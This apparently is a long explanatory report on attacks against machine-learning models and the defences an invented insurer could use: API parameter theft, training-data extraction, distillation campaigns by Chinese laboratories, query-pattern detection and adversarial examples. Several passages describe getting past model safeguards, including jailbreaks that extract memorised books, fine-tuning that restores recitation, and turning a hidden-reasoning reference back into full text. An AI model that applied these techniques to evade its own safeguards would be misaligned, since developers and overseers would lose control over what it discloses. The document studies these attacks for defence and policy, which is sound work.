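In early 2024, with OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. Finding only the hidden width of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't attempt it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

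The layer holds only about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, or 131 million, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to get further into the network. Their result matters more as a warning about API design, since combining two harmless-looking options leaked a secret. The attack needs more scores per answer than the model's hidden width, so a classifier that chooses between "genuine" and "fraudulent" doesn't leak its width this way, even if it returns exact scores.

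### Training data that comes back out

An attacker who copies a model can use the copy to expose people in the original's training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people the original was trained on. Reconstructing the faces directly through the API would have taken about 800,000 queries.

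Language models can leak more directly, by repeating text they have memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. They also found that larger models leaked more.

Chatbots at first seemed safer because post-training had made them converse instead of continuing whatever text they received. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) bypassed this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began producing other text. Most of it was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), this made ChatGPT emit training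 data 150 times as often as in normal use.

The recent work goes after whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first and needed a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers varied the spelling and layout of their instruction until one version worked. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs gave:

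| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |

The shares are conservative because they count only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Attempts to extract a novel published after the models' training failed at the first step, as expected if the method recovers memorised text. But Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most of their attempts still recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety.

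GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers could reach other memorised text by starting again from the openings of later chapters. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and changing the request and settings made this less frequent. After a 90-day warning to the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

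Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can make a model recite memorised text that it previously would not. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. When given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of them. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on one book, but machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning on text from the original training data probably restores access to other memorised text.

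The 85–90% figure uses a looser measure than Ahmed and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues drew 100 answers for each excerpt and counted every word that appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any of them. When they tested on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But some runs exceeded 460 words, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning never produced one longer than 26. The version of Llama 3.1 without chat training recited text freely. The chat version recited hardly any, but fine-tuning brought most of the text back.

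Both teams were mainly interested in copyright, but the insurer should worry about its claim letters. Memorisation grows with repetition, so a model is less likely to reproduce a single letter in full than a famous book that appears many times in its training data. The GPT-2 result shows that it can still happen, and even a few lines about someone's injuries would be harmful. The insurer also can't assume that its fine-tuning left the supplier's safeguards against recitation intact.

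According to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the joint guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners recommends classifying a system's outputs at the same level of sensitivity as its inputs. If a letter contains medical details, the insurer should store and share a model's summary of that letter as medical information too. Answers can also repeat training data, so it would be safer to classify them at the level of the input or the training data, whichever is higher. The insurer can make an exception for the word "paid", which the garage has to see, but it should decide on such exceptions separately for each type of output.

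### What each control costs

None of the usual controls stops every kind of leak. Some protect the model's parameters, others protect its training data, and most also make the model less useful to honest users.

| Control | What it makes harder | What gets round it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Solving for parameters | More queries near the dividing line | Knowing how close a case was |
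| Rounding | Exact solutions | Extra queries | Small differences between cases |
| Fewer scores | Recovering the last layer | Inferring the scores through other settings | Control over the output, easier debugging |
| Summarised reasoning | Training a student on the full working | Training it on the final answers | A way to check the working |
| Noise | Precise measurements | Averaging many answers | Reliable scores |
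| Differential privacy in training | Recovering one person's data | Facts repeated across many examples | Accuracy, especially on rare cases |
| Watermarks | Denying that a model is a copy | Altering or retraining the copy | Some correct answers |
| Outputs made harder to train on | Distillation | Rewriting the outputs before training | Answer quality, permitted distillation |

**Labels only.** The insurer can't reveal less than the label, because a claimant always finds out whether they were paid. One of two labels carries at most one bit of information, while a score with five decimal places can carry about 17. Garages will also want to know why the insurer referred a claim. Choosing the reason from a fixed list of eight would add at most three bits, but an explanation written by the language model would reveal far more and could contain parts of someone else's letter.

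**Rounding.** Suppose the API in the 20-feature example rounds scores to two decimals. A score of 0.05 could then be anything from 0.045 to 0.055, and 0.20 anything from 0.195 to 0.205. The rival can conclude only that the first weight is between 1.43 and 1.70, but more queries would narrow the range. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimals did nothing to protect models similar to logistic regression. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than an attack using labels alone. Rounding protected most decision trees better, because several endpoints then had the same score and the attacker could not use it to tell them apart. A garage would have little use for a third decimal, so the insurer should round any score it has to show.

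An API that returns no log-probabilities can still leak them if it lets users bias tokens. An attacker adjusts the bias until the model's choice of token changes, which shows how far apart the scores were. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per score this way, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see the top five scores. They suggest letting customers use either biases or log-probabilities in a query, but not both, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack, but customers could no longer use biases to steer a model's style. The insurer's garages need neither biases nor log-probabilities, so the insurer can switch both off.

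**Summarised reasoning.** Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can show users only a short summary. This gives someone copying the model less to train on, because a student model learns more from full reasoning than from answers alone. But users still see the final answers and can ask for detailed explanations in them. Summaries are most likely to hurt people who check the model's work. A claims handler who sees only a summary may not notice that the model misread a date, so the insurer should keep the full text for its own staff.

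**Noise.** Adding random noise to each score makes the attacker's equations inexact, but averaging n answers to the same query reduces the error by a factor of √n, so 100 repeats cut it tenfold. The owner can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, though the attacker may then send slightly different inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that enough noise would prevent last-layer recovery but might make a model less useful. If the insurer uses noise, it should add it after deciding whether to pay a claim, so that the noise doesn't affect the decision.

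**Differential privacy.** This method limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, usually by capping each example's influence and adding noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

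With ε = 0.1, including one person's letter raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which mostly harms accuracy on unusual cases, such as claims for vintage cars. The guarantee is weaker for someone with several letters in the archive. Five letters could raise the probability by up to about 65% (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65), so the insurer should group letters by claimant. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data the supplier used to train the base model.

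Differential privacy doesn't prevent model copying. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but an attacker can recover all the model's parameters from a few answers. The researchers suggest protecting the parameters with a similar guarantee, but leave open how that would work.

**Watermarks.** A watermark is a hidden pattern that helps an owner show that another model is a copy. Asokan's slides, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, describe two ways to add one to a classifier. The owner can train the model to give wrong labels to a few odd inputs, but a copy made through the API may not pick these up. Alternatively, the API can return wrong answers to a small share of queries, so that a copy learns them. If the insurer did this for one claim in 1,000, about 40 of its 40,000 automatic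 payments a year would get a deliberately wrong answer.

Asokan judges that watermarks reduce a model's usefulness and tend not to survive attempts to remove them. A dishonest accuser can also use them to incriminate an innocent company. The accuser prepares adversarial examples that fool many models in the same way, registers them as a watermark, and then shows that a rival's independent model gives the expected wrong answers. A judge could generate or check the watermarks to prevent this, but that would be slow or expensive. A watermark might support the insurer's case against a former partner, but it would be weak evidence without query logs or a contract.

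**Outputs made harder to train on.** A provider can change the wording or choice of its model's answers so that they stay useful to people but teach less to a model trained on them. A copier may remove much of this effect by having another model paraphrase the answers, and can also discard the answers that make the training worse. Customers with permission to distil the model would get worse results, and ordinary users might get worse answers. Before paying for this defence, a buyer should ask the supplier for tests against an attacker who adapts to it. It would not help in the insurer's case, because the garages receive a verdict and no text.

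Controls can also interfere with each other. A watermark that depends on a few odd training examples works only if the model memorises them, but differential privacy limits memorisation. Asokan says that researchers usually test a defence only against the risk it addresses, and describes rules for predicting which defences conflict. The rules were right for 81% of 30 untried combinations, so they are useful for choosing what to test first. The insurer can avoid the conflict between the watermark and differential privacy by leaving out the watermark. It would do better to put the effort into private fine-tuning for the claim letters, and to keep that only if the model still handles rare claims well enough.

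## Deciding who may query and watching for copying

Rounding scores and withholding text limit how much a user can learn from a single answer. The insurer must also decide who gets answers, how many each user may collect, and what to do about a garage that seems to be building a copy of the model.

### Five levels of access

Owners can sort users by how much they know about each user and how easily they could hold that user to account. The insurer's examples are again invented.

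| Level | What the owner knows | What it can reasonably allow | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | An internet address | A few queries, answered with labels | A driver checking a photograph on the website |
| Registered | An email address and a payment card | Queries up to a quota | A broker trying out the API |
| Identity-checked | A verified person or company | Higher quotas and riskier functions | A garage that has shown its trade registration |
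| Contracted | A partner it can sue | Fine-tuning, or a copy of the weights under agreed conditions | The 400 partner garages |
| Internal | An employee | Scores, logs and weights, for those who need them | Engineers and investigators |

Each level sets the maximum access a user can have, and a user can be given less. For example, the insurer has a contract with every garage but no reason to let any of them do more than query the model. Anyone allowed to fine-tune a model is also a source of untrusted training data, so their examples need the same checks as any other batch.

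The *weights* are the bulk of a model's parameters. Whoever holds them can run the model in private as often as they like and train away its safeguards. Publishing the weights makes the access rule permanently unenforceable, because nobody can recall the copies. Defenders of open weights think the benefits justify this loss. In a 2024 report on open-weight models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed wider participation in research, less market control by a few large developers, and the chance for users to keep their data to themselves. The insurer would benefit from that privacy, because it could run an open model on its own machines to read letters containing medical details. But if it published its own fraud models, it would mostly help fraudsters, who could then test their claims on them in private.

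### What quotas and identity checks cost a copier

Suppose a copier needs N answers at a price of p each. Setting up an account costs c, and each account yields q answers before it reaches its quota or the owner closes it. Then:

cost = N × p + (N ÷ q) × c

To use invented figures, if each account has a quota of 500 answers, collecting 10 million answers takes 20,000 accounts. If each account requires a disposable email address and a virtual payment card that together cost $1, the total is $20,000. If an identity check raises the cost per account to $50, the total is $1 million. Halving the quota would double either total, but it would also halve the number of answers available to honest heavy users.

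Quotas alone do little against a copier who spreads requests thinly across many accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an operation by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account sent about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is below any quota that ordinary customers would accept. A larger operation by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a quota could have slowed.

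Identity checks make accounts harder to get, but someone trying to copy a model can avoid the checks by stealing an account that has already passed them. Anthropic found that the services reselling access to its models often used API credentials stolen from legitimate companies.

The insurer can guard against copying more easily than a company selling access to the public. A copier who sees only "paid" or "referred" would need about 1,050 answers to copy the simple 20-feature model. With a limit of ten claims a day per garage, one garage would need 105 days and ten garages together would need 11. Setting up ten garages with premises and trade registrations costs far more than opening ten email accounts, and a partner garage risks losing business.

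### Where developers drew the line in 2026

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It can also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling access or of operating from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

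Anthropic kept its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, from the general public. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to selected users. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, which fits the idea that copiers target models for which accounts are easy to get. Outsiders can still get into a restricted model. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

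Restricting one model may also lead copiers to target another. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and that its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because they thought these were less well protected. An owner that protects its newest model should therefore check what copiers can still extract from its older ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that Anthropic has since strengthened the isolation between its models.

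### The distillation dispute

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about those who train on a competitor's answers without permission.

It grew out of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article arguing for sanctions, says that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

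Three American developers made detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and disguised their requests by routing them through third parties. Google reported more extraction attempts against Gemini, including the campaign of 100,000 prompts. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), blaming three Chinese laboratories for over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

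| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions | Request data traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer vision, agents that use tools | Request data matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents that write code and use tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its published plans |

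DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The reported counts grew during the year. Soon after the first accusation against Alibaba, Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gave Anthropic's count as 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. The September report put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July. It also attributed 23 million to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

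In the September report, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. One of Moonshot's customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. If the account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent an American company data from people who had never agreed to use Claude.

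Both firms also got around the practice of showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. Claude's API returned a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, and the software used that reference to look up the text later in the conversation. The firms saved the reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. The insurer would make the same mistake if it let anyone who types in a claim number read the investigator's notes. Such a reference should work only for the account and conversation that received it.

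### What governments have done

In an April 2026 White House memo, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation of American models. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management. He also argued that distilled models' abilities might not last as detection improved, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

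American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said distillation was the core of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

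The threats had led to few penalties by mid-October. Zhou found that the United States had not put any company on its Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies named on it. The article in Just Security proposes starting with that list, then sanctioning individuals, and then the laboratories themselves, because copiers lose almost nothing if they face only defences. But the article also mentions that Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for aiding China's military. According to Anthropic, Zhipu distilled Claude 17 months later, so a listing alone evidently doesn't stop a company that gets access through false accounts.

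A rule that took effect on 19 November also puts pressure on the same companies. It covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocked distillation to slow the smaller updates first, because they depend on post-training. Limits on computing power would do more to delay flagship models.

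### What the accused and the critics say

China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

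Some critics object to the word "attack". Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI companies are politically foolish", 2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, argues that Anthropic put three different complaints under one name. According to the essay, training on a model's answers is a breach of contract, opening accounts under false names is fraud, and forwarding customers' questions is a data protection issue. The essay says the combined term serves a campaign to make training on another model's outputs illegal in itself.

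This distinction is sound, even if the motive is harder to establish. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training competing models on their outputs in their terms, so a breach is primarily a matter between the company and its customer. Using stolen payment cards is a crime, whatever the thief does with the model's answers. The insurer's contracts with garages should have separate clauses against sharing accounts, training a model on the verdicts, and passing on other people's claims. The insurer could then act on a shared account without proving that anyone built a copy.

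Others accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their models on text taken from the internet without asking. Elon Musk said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The reply in Just Security is that the distillers used tens of thousands of false accounts to get around access controls, while courts can hold American companies liable for infringing copyright. That reply answers the charge about methods but does not explain why a model's answers deserve more protection than a novelist's writing.

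The evidence is also open to question. The companies making the accusations hold the logs, compete with the accused and, in Anthropic's case, campaign for restrictions on chip exports. The dates in the government advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, which could explain part of the mismatch, but not the inclusion of models released after that period. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

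Evidence other than those logs supports the basic claim that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, many of which describe the practice openly. In a 2024 paper, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Such documents can't show who opened false accounts. Similar reports from three competing companies make the fraud likely, but an outsider can't check how many of the exchanges came from each laboratory.

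The least certain part is how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Even Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

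### Detecting a copier from the queries

PRADA, a detection method published in 2019 by Juuti, Szyller, Marchal and Asokan, checks each customer's queries for unnatural patterns. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query that the same customer sent and the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances tend to follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks distort that curve because they generate queries by making small, regular changes to a few starting examples. PRADA tests the distances statistically and raises an alarm when they no longer fit a bell curve.

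At the insurer, this would probably detect a rival who repeatedly submits the same claim with slightly different repair costs. It would be less likely to detect a rival who submits real claims from a busy garage, since those vary as honest claims do. Someone copying the model can also spread suspicious queries across several accounts or mix them with ordinary ones.

Karchmer proved in 2023 that this weakness extends beyond PRADA to other *observational* defences, which try to recognise copiers from the queries they send. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient observational defence can guarantee both that honest customers can work freely and that nobody can reconstruct the model. The proof uses *covert learning*, a technique he had developed with Canetti. The copier makes queries that no efficient test can distinguish from innocent ones, then uses secret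 information about how it made them to work out the model from the answers. The result assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied mathematical problem, is hard.

Nobody has reported a copier using this method, and it would be hard to apply to claims, which need believable photographs and letters. The theorem also covers only what the owner can learn from the queries, not who paid for an account or which other accounts share its computer. That is a good reason for the insurer to work on identities and contracts before buying software that analyses queries.

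### Looking across accounts

Developers mostly describe signals that come from comparing accounts. Anthropic spotted DeepSeek's accounts by their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In an example Anthropic gives, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anyone might send that prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

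The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more heavily than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want providers to share what they find, because copiers spread requests over several models and cloud services. If one provider wrongly reports an honest customer's account, others that trust the report could shut the customer out as well.

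Closing accounts one at a time rarely ends a copying campaign. One reselling service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so it can act against all the accounts together.

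Small tests can precede a large campaign. In one case, a laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked on a larger scale. Similarly, a garage might file a run of odd claims with the insurer, most of which fail, and then settle on one kind. The insurer should keep the refused claims because they may contain the earliest warning.

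### When most alarms are false

Copiers are rare among customers, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Take an invented service with 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers. The detector catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

- copiers flagged: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- honest accounts flagged: 999,000 × 0.5% = 4,995
- share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 4,995) = 16%

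If the service closed every flagged account, it would shut out about five honest customers for each copier.

A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose an investigator checks payment records and confirms 90% of the flagged copiers, but also mistakenly confirms 5% of the flagged honest accounts. That leaves 855 copiers and about 250 honest customers, so 77% of the confirmed flags are right. A second classifier that looks at the same queries would repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so it would improve the result much less.

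On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, according to "early evidence". The methods restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts and add a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the false-positive rate as less than 0.1%. In the invented service, a rate of 0.1% would flag 999 honest accounts along with the 950 copiers, so just under half the flags would be correct. If the rate applies to requests instead, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests should expect up to ten wrong refusals.

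Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and it refers to the reasoning text that distillers extracted. The figures would not include a copier who had found an undetected route. The text that distillers still extract may also be enough to be useful. If the 90% cut applied to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would fall to 15 million, nearly as many as all three laboratories' campaigns combined in the February account. Anthropic says its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The reported delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which Reuters said was originally due in November, is weak evidence either way because the new limits on computing power arrived in the same month.

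The same detector would be more practical for the insurer. If two of its 400 garages were copying, the detector would flag about two copiers and two honest garages. Only half the flags would be right, but an investigator could phone all four garages in a morning.

### Responding to a flag

Since many flags are wrong, the first response should be easy to reverse. A request for identification or a temporary quota delays an honest customer, but a ban may put them out of business. The insurer could slow a flagged garage's claims, ask about them, and suspend the account only if the answers don't make sense.

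Detection errors weaken the case for two measures now in use or under discussion. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the copies worse. At 16% accuracy, most of the people receiving altered answers would be honest, and they wouldn't know. Anthropic charges persistent abusers for queries it blocks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Charging is a sensible deterrent, but customers wrongly taken for abusers would be charged too, so they need a way to claim refunds.

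Secret measures also damage trust when people discover them. *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, an article in the Spanish technology magazine Xataka, reports that in March Anthropic quietly began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones and domains linked to Chinese AI companies. Anthropic withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it. Checking time zones can also flag honest customers, who can hardly contest a flag if they don't know what triggered it.

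### Who gets shut out

According to the same article, Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for various reasons. If just 1% of those decisions were mistaken, 114,000 people or companies wrongly lost access. Limits also exclude honest people when they work as intended. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although a few could have had military uses.

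Stricter checks also affect groups that do useful work. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because copiers exploited those routes most often. Students and small companies tend to have the least paperwork to prove who they are. Security researchers' queries also look like an attacker's, because researchers find a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

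The restrictions on the strongest cyber models create an imbalance for people who defend computer systems. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, and a US government centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic warned that it rivalled Mythos in hacking, according to Ruberry. Attackers can download it and remove its safeguards. A hospital's security team can download it too, but without selected-user status it can't use Mythos or Astra's full cyber capabilities. Restricting the strongest models still makes sense while they are clearly ahead of the open ones, but as the gap closes, the benefit shrinks and the restrictions still hinder defenders.

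In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service and the threat of losing an account discourage outside safety researchers from testing models for dangerous faults. They proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies for this protection, and researchers would have a way to appeal.

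The proposal gives outsiders a part in choosing testers because a company that chooses its own can leave out those likely to embarrass it. For example, Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

A protected route will attract copiers, as the educational accounts did. But testing for faults usually takes far fewer answers than training a competing model, so a quota could be generous for a reviewed researcher and still be of little use to a copier. Even the sanctions proposed in Just Security include an exception for talks on AI safety with the listed laboratories.

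The insurer can offer something similar at little cost. It could invite an outside tester to file invented claims against a separate copy of its models. The contract would set a quota and let the tester publish once the insurer has had time to fix the fault. No payment would depend on the results, and the insurer would keep the tester's claims out of its training data. A garage that thinks the insurer has flagged it unfairly should be able to reach a named person who can see the evidence and restore the account.

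## Measuring how predictions hold up under attack

An outside tester who files invented claims can report what share of them the insurer's models approved. To interpret that figure, the insurer needs to know what the tester was allowed to change, because a model whose output doesn't change when a few pixels are altered may still accept a photograph of a different car. Image researchers have a standard way to state such limits, and most of the mathematics of adversarial examples depends on it.

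### Ordinary and adversarial error

The *loss*, written L(x, y; θ), measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on an input x whose correct answer is y. Ordinary error is the average loss over inputs from the same source as the training data:

ordinary error = average of L(x, y; θ)

Adversarial error lets an attacker add a change δ to every input and counts the worst result:

adversarial error = average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

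Δ is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to a picture. Most research limits the size of δ in one of two ways. An *ℓ∞ limit* of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An *ℓ2 limit* applies to the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use both limits in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* and say that the right Δ depends on the application.

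Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit. A test may miss the most damaging change, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

A model can have low ordinary error but high adversarial error. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs researchers usually use to compare defences, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose a model multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by 8/255 (about 0.031) raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, which shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by only 0.017. Ordinary testing will almost never find the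 harmful combination by chance, which is why Mądry and Kolter compared adversarial noise to a "needle in a haystack".

### How an attacker finds the change

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input, using the same tool, the gradient. The standard method, *projected gradient descent*, works like this:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
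2. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from other random changes and keep the worst result.

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient from the model's scores. For each pixel value, the attacker sends one copy of the picture with the value slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

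slope ≈ (loss with the value raised by h − loss with it lowered by h) ÷ 2h

This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture, though newer methods need fewer. The average garage has 100 automatically paid claims a year, so it would need about 61 years to make that many queries. It also doesn't see the scores.

Searching on a substitute model, as researchers did with the leaky spam filter, is more practical because adversarial examples often *transfer* between models. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained on different samples from the same source rely on the same weak clues, so a change that reverses those clues fools all of them.

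### Training on the attacks

*Adversarial training* chooses the parameters that minimise adversarial error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training pictures with the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked pictures, and repeats with the next batch. The inner search is only approximate. Mądry found that searches from different random starts ended at similar losses, which suggests that a longer search wouldn't find a much higher loss, but he said he had no proof.

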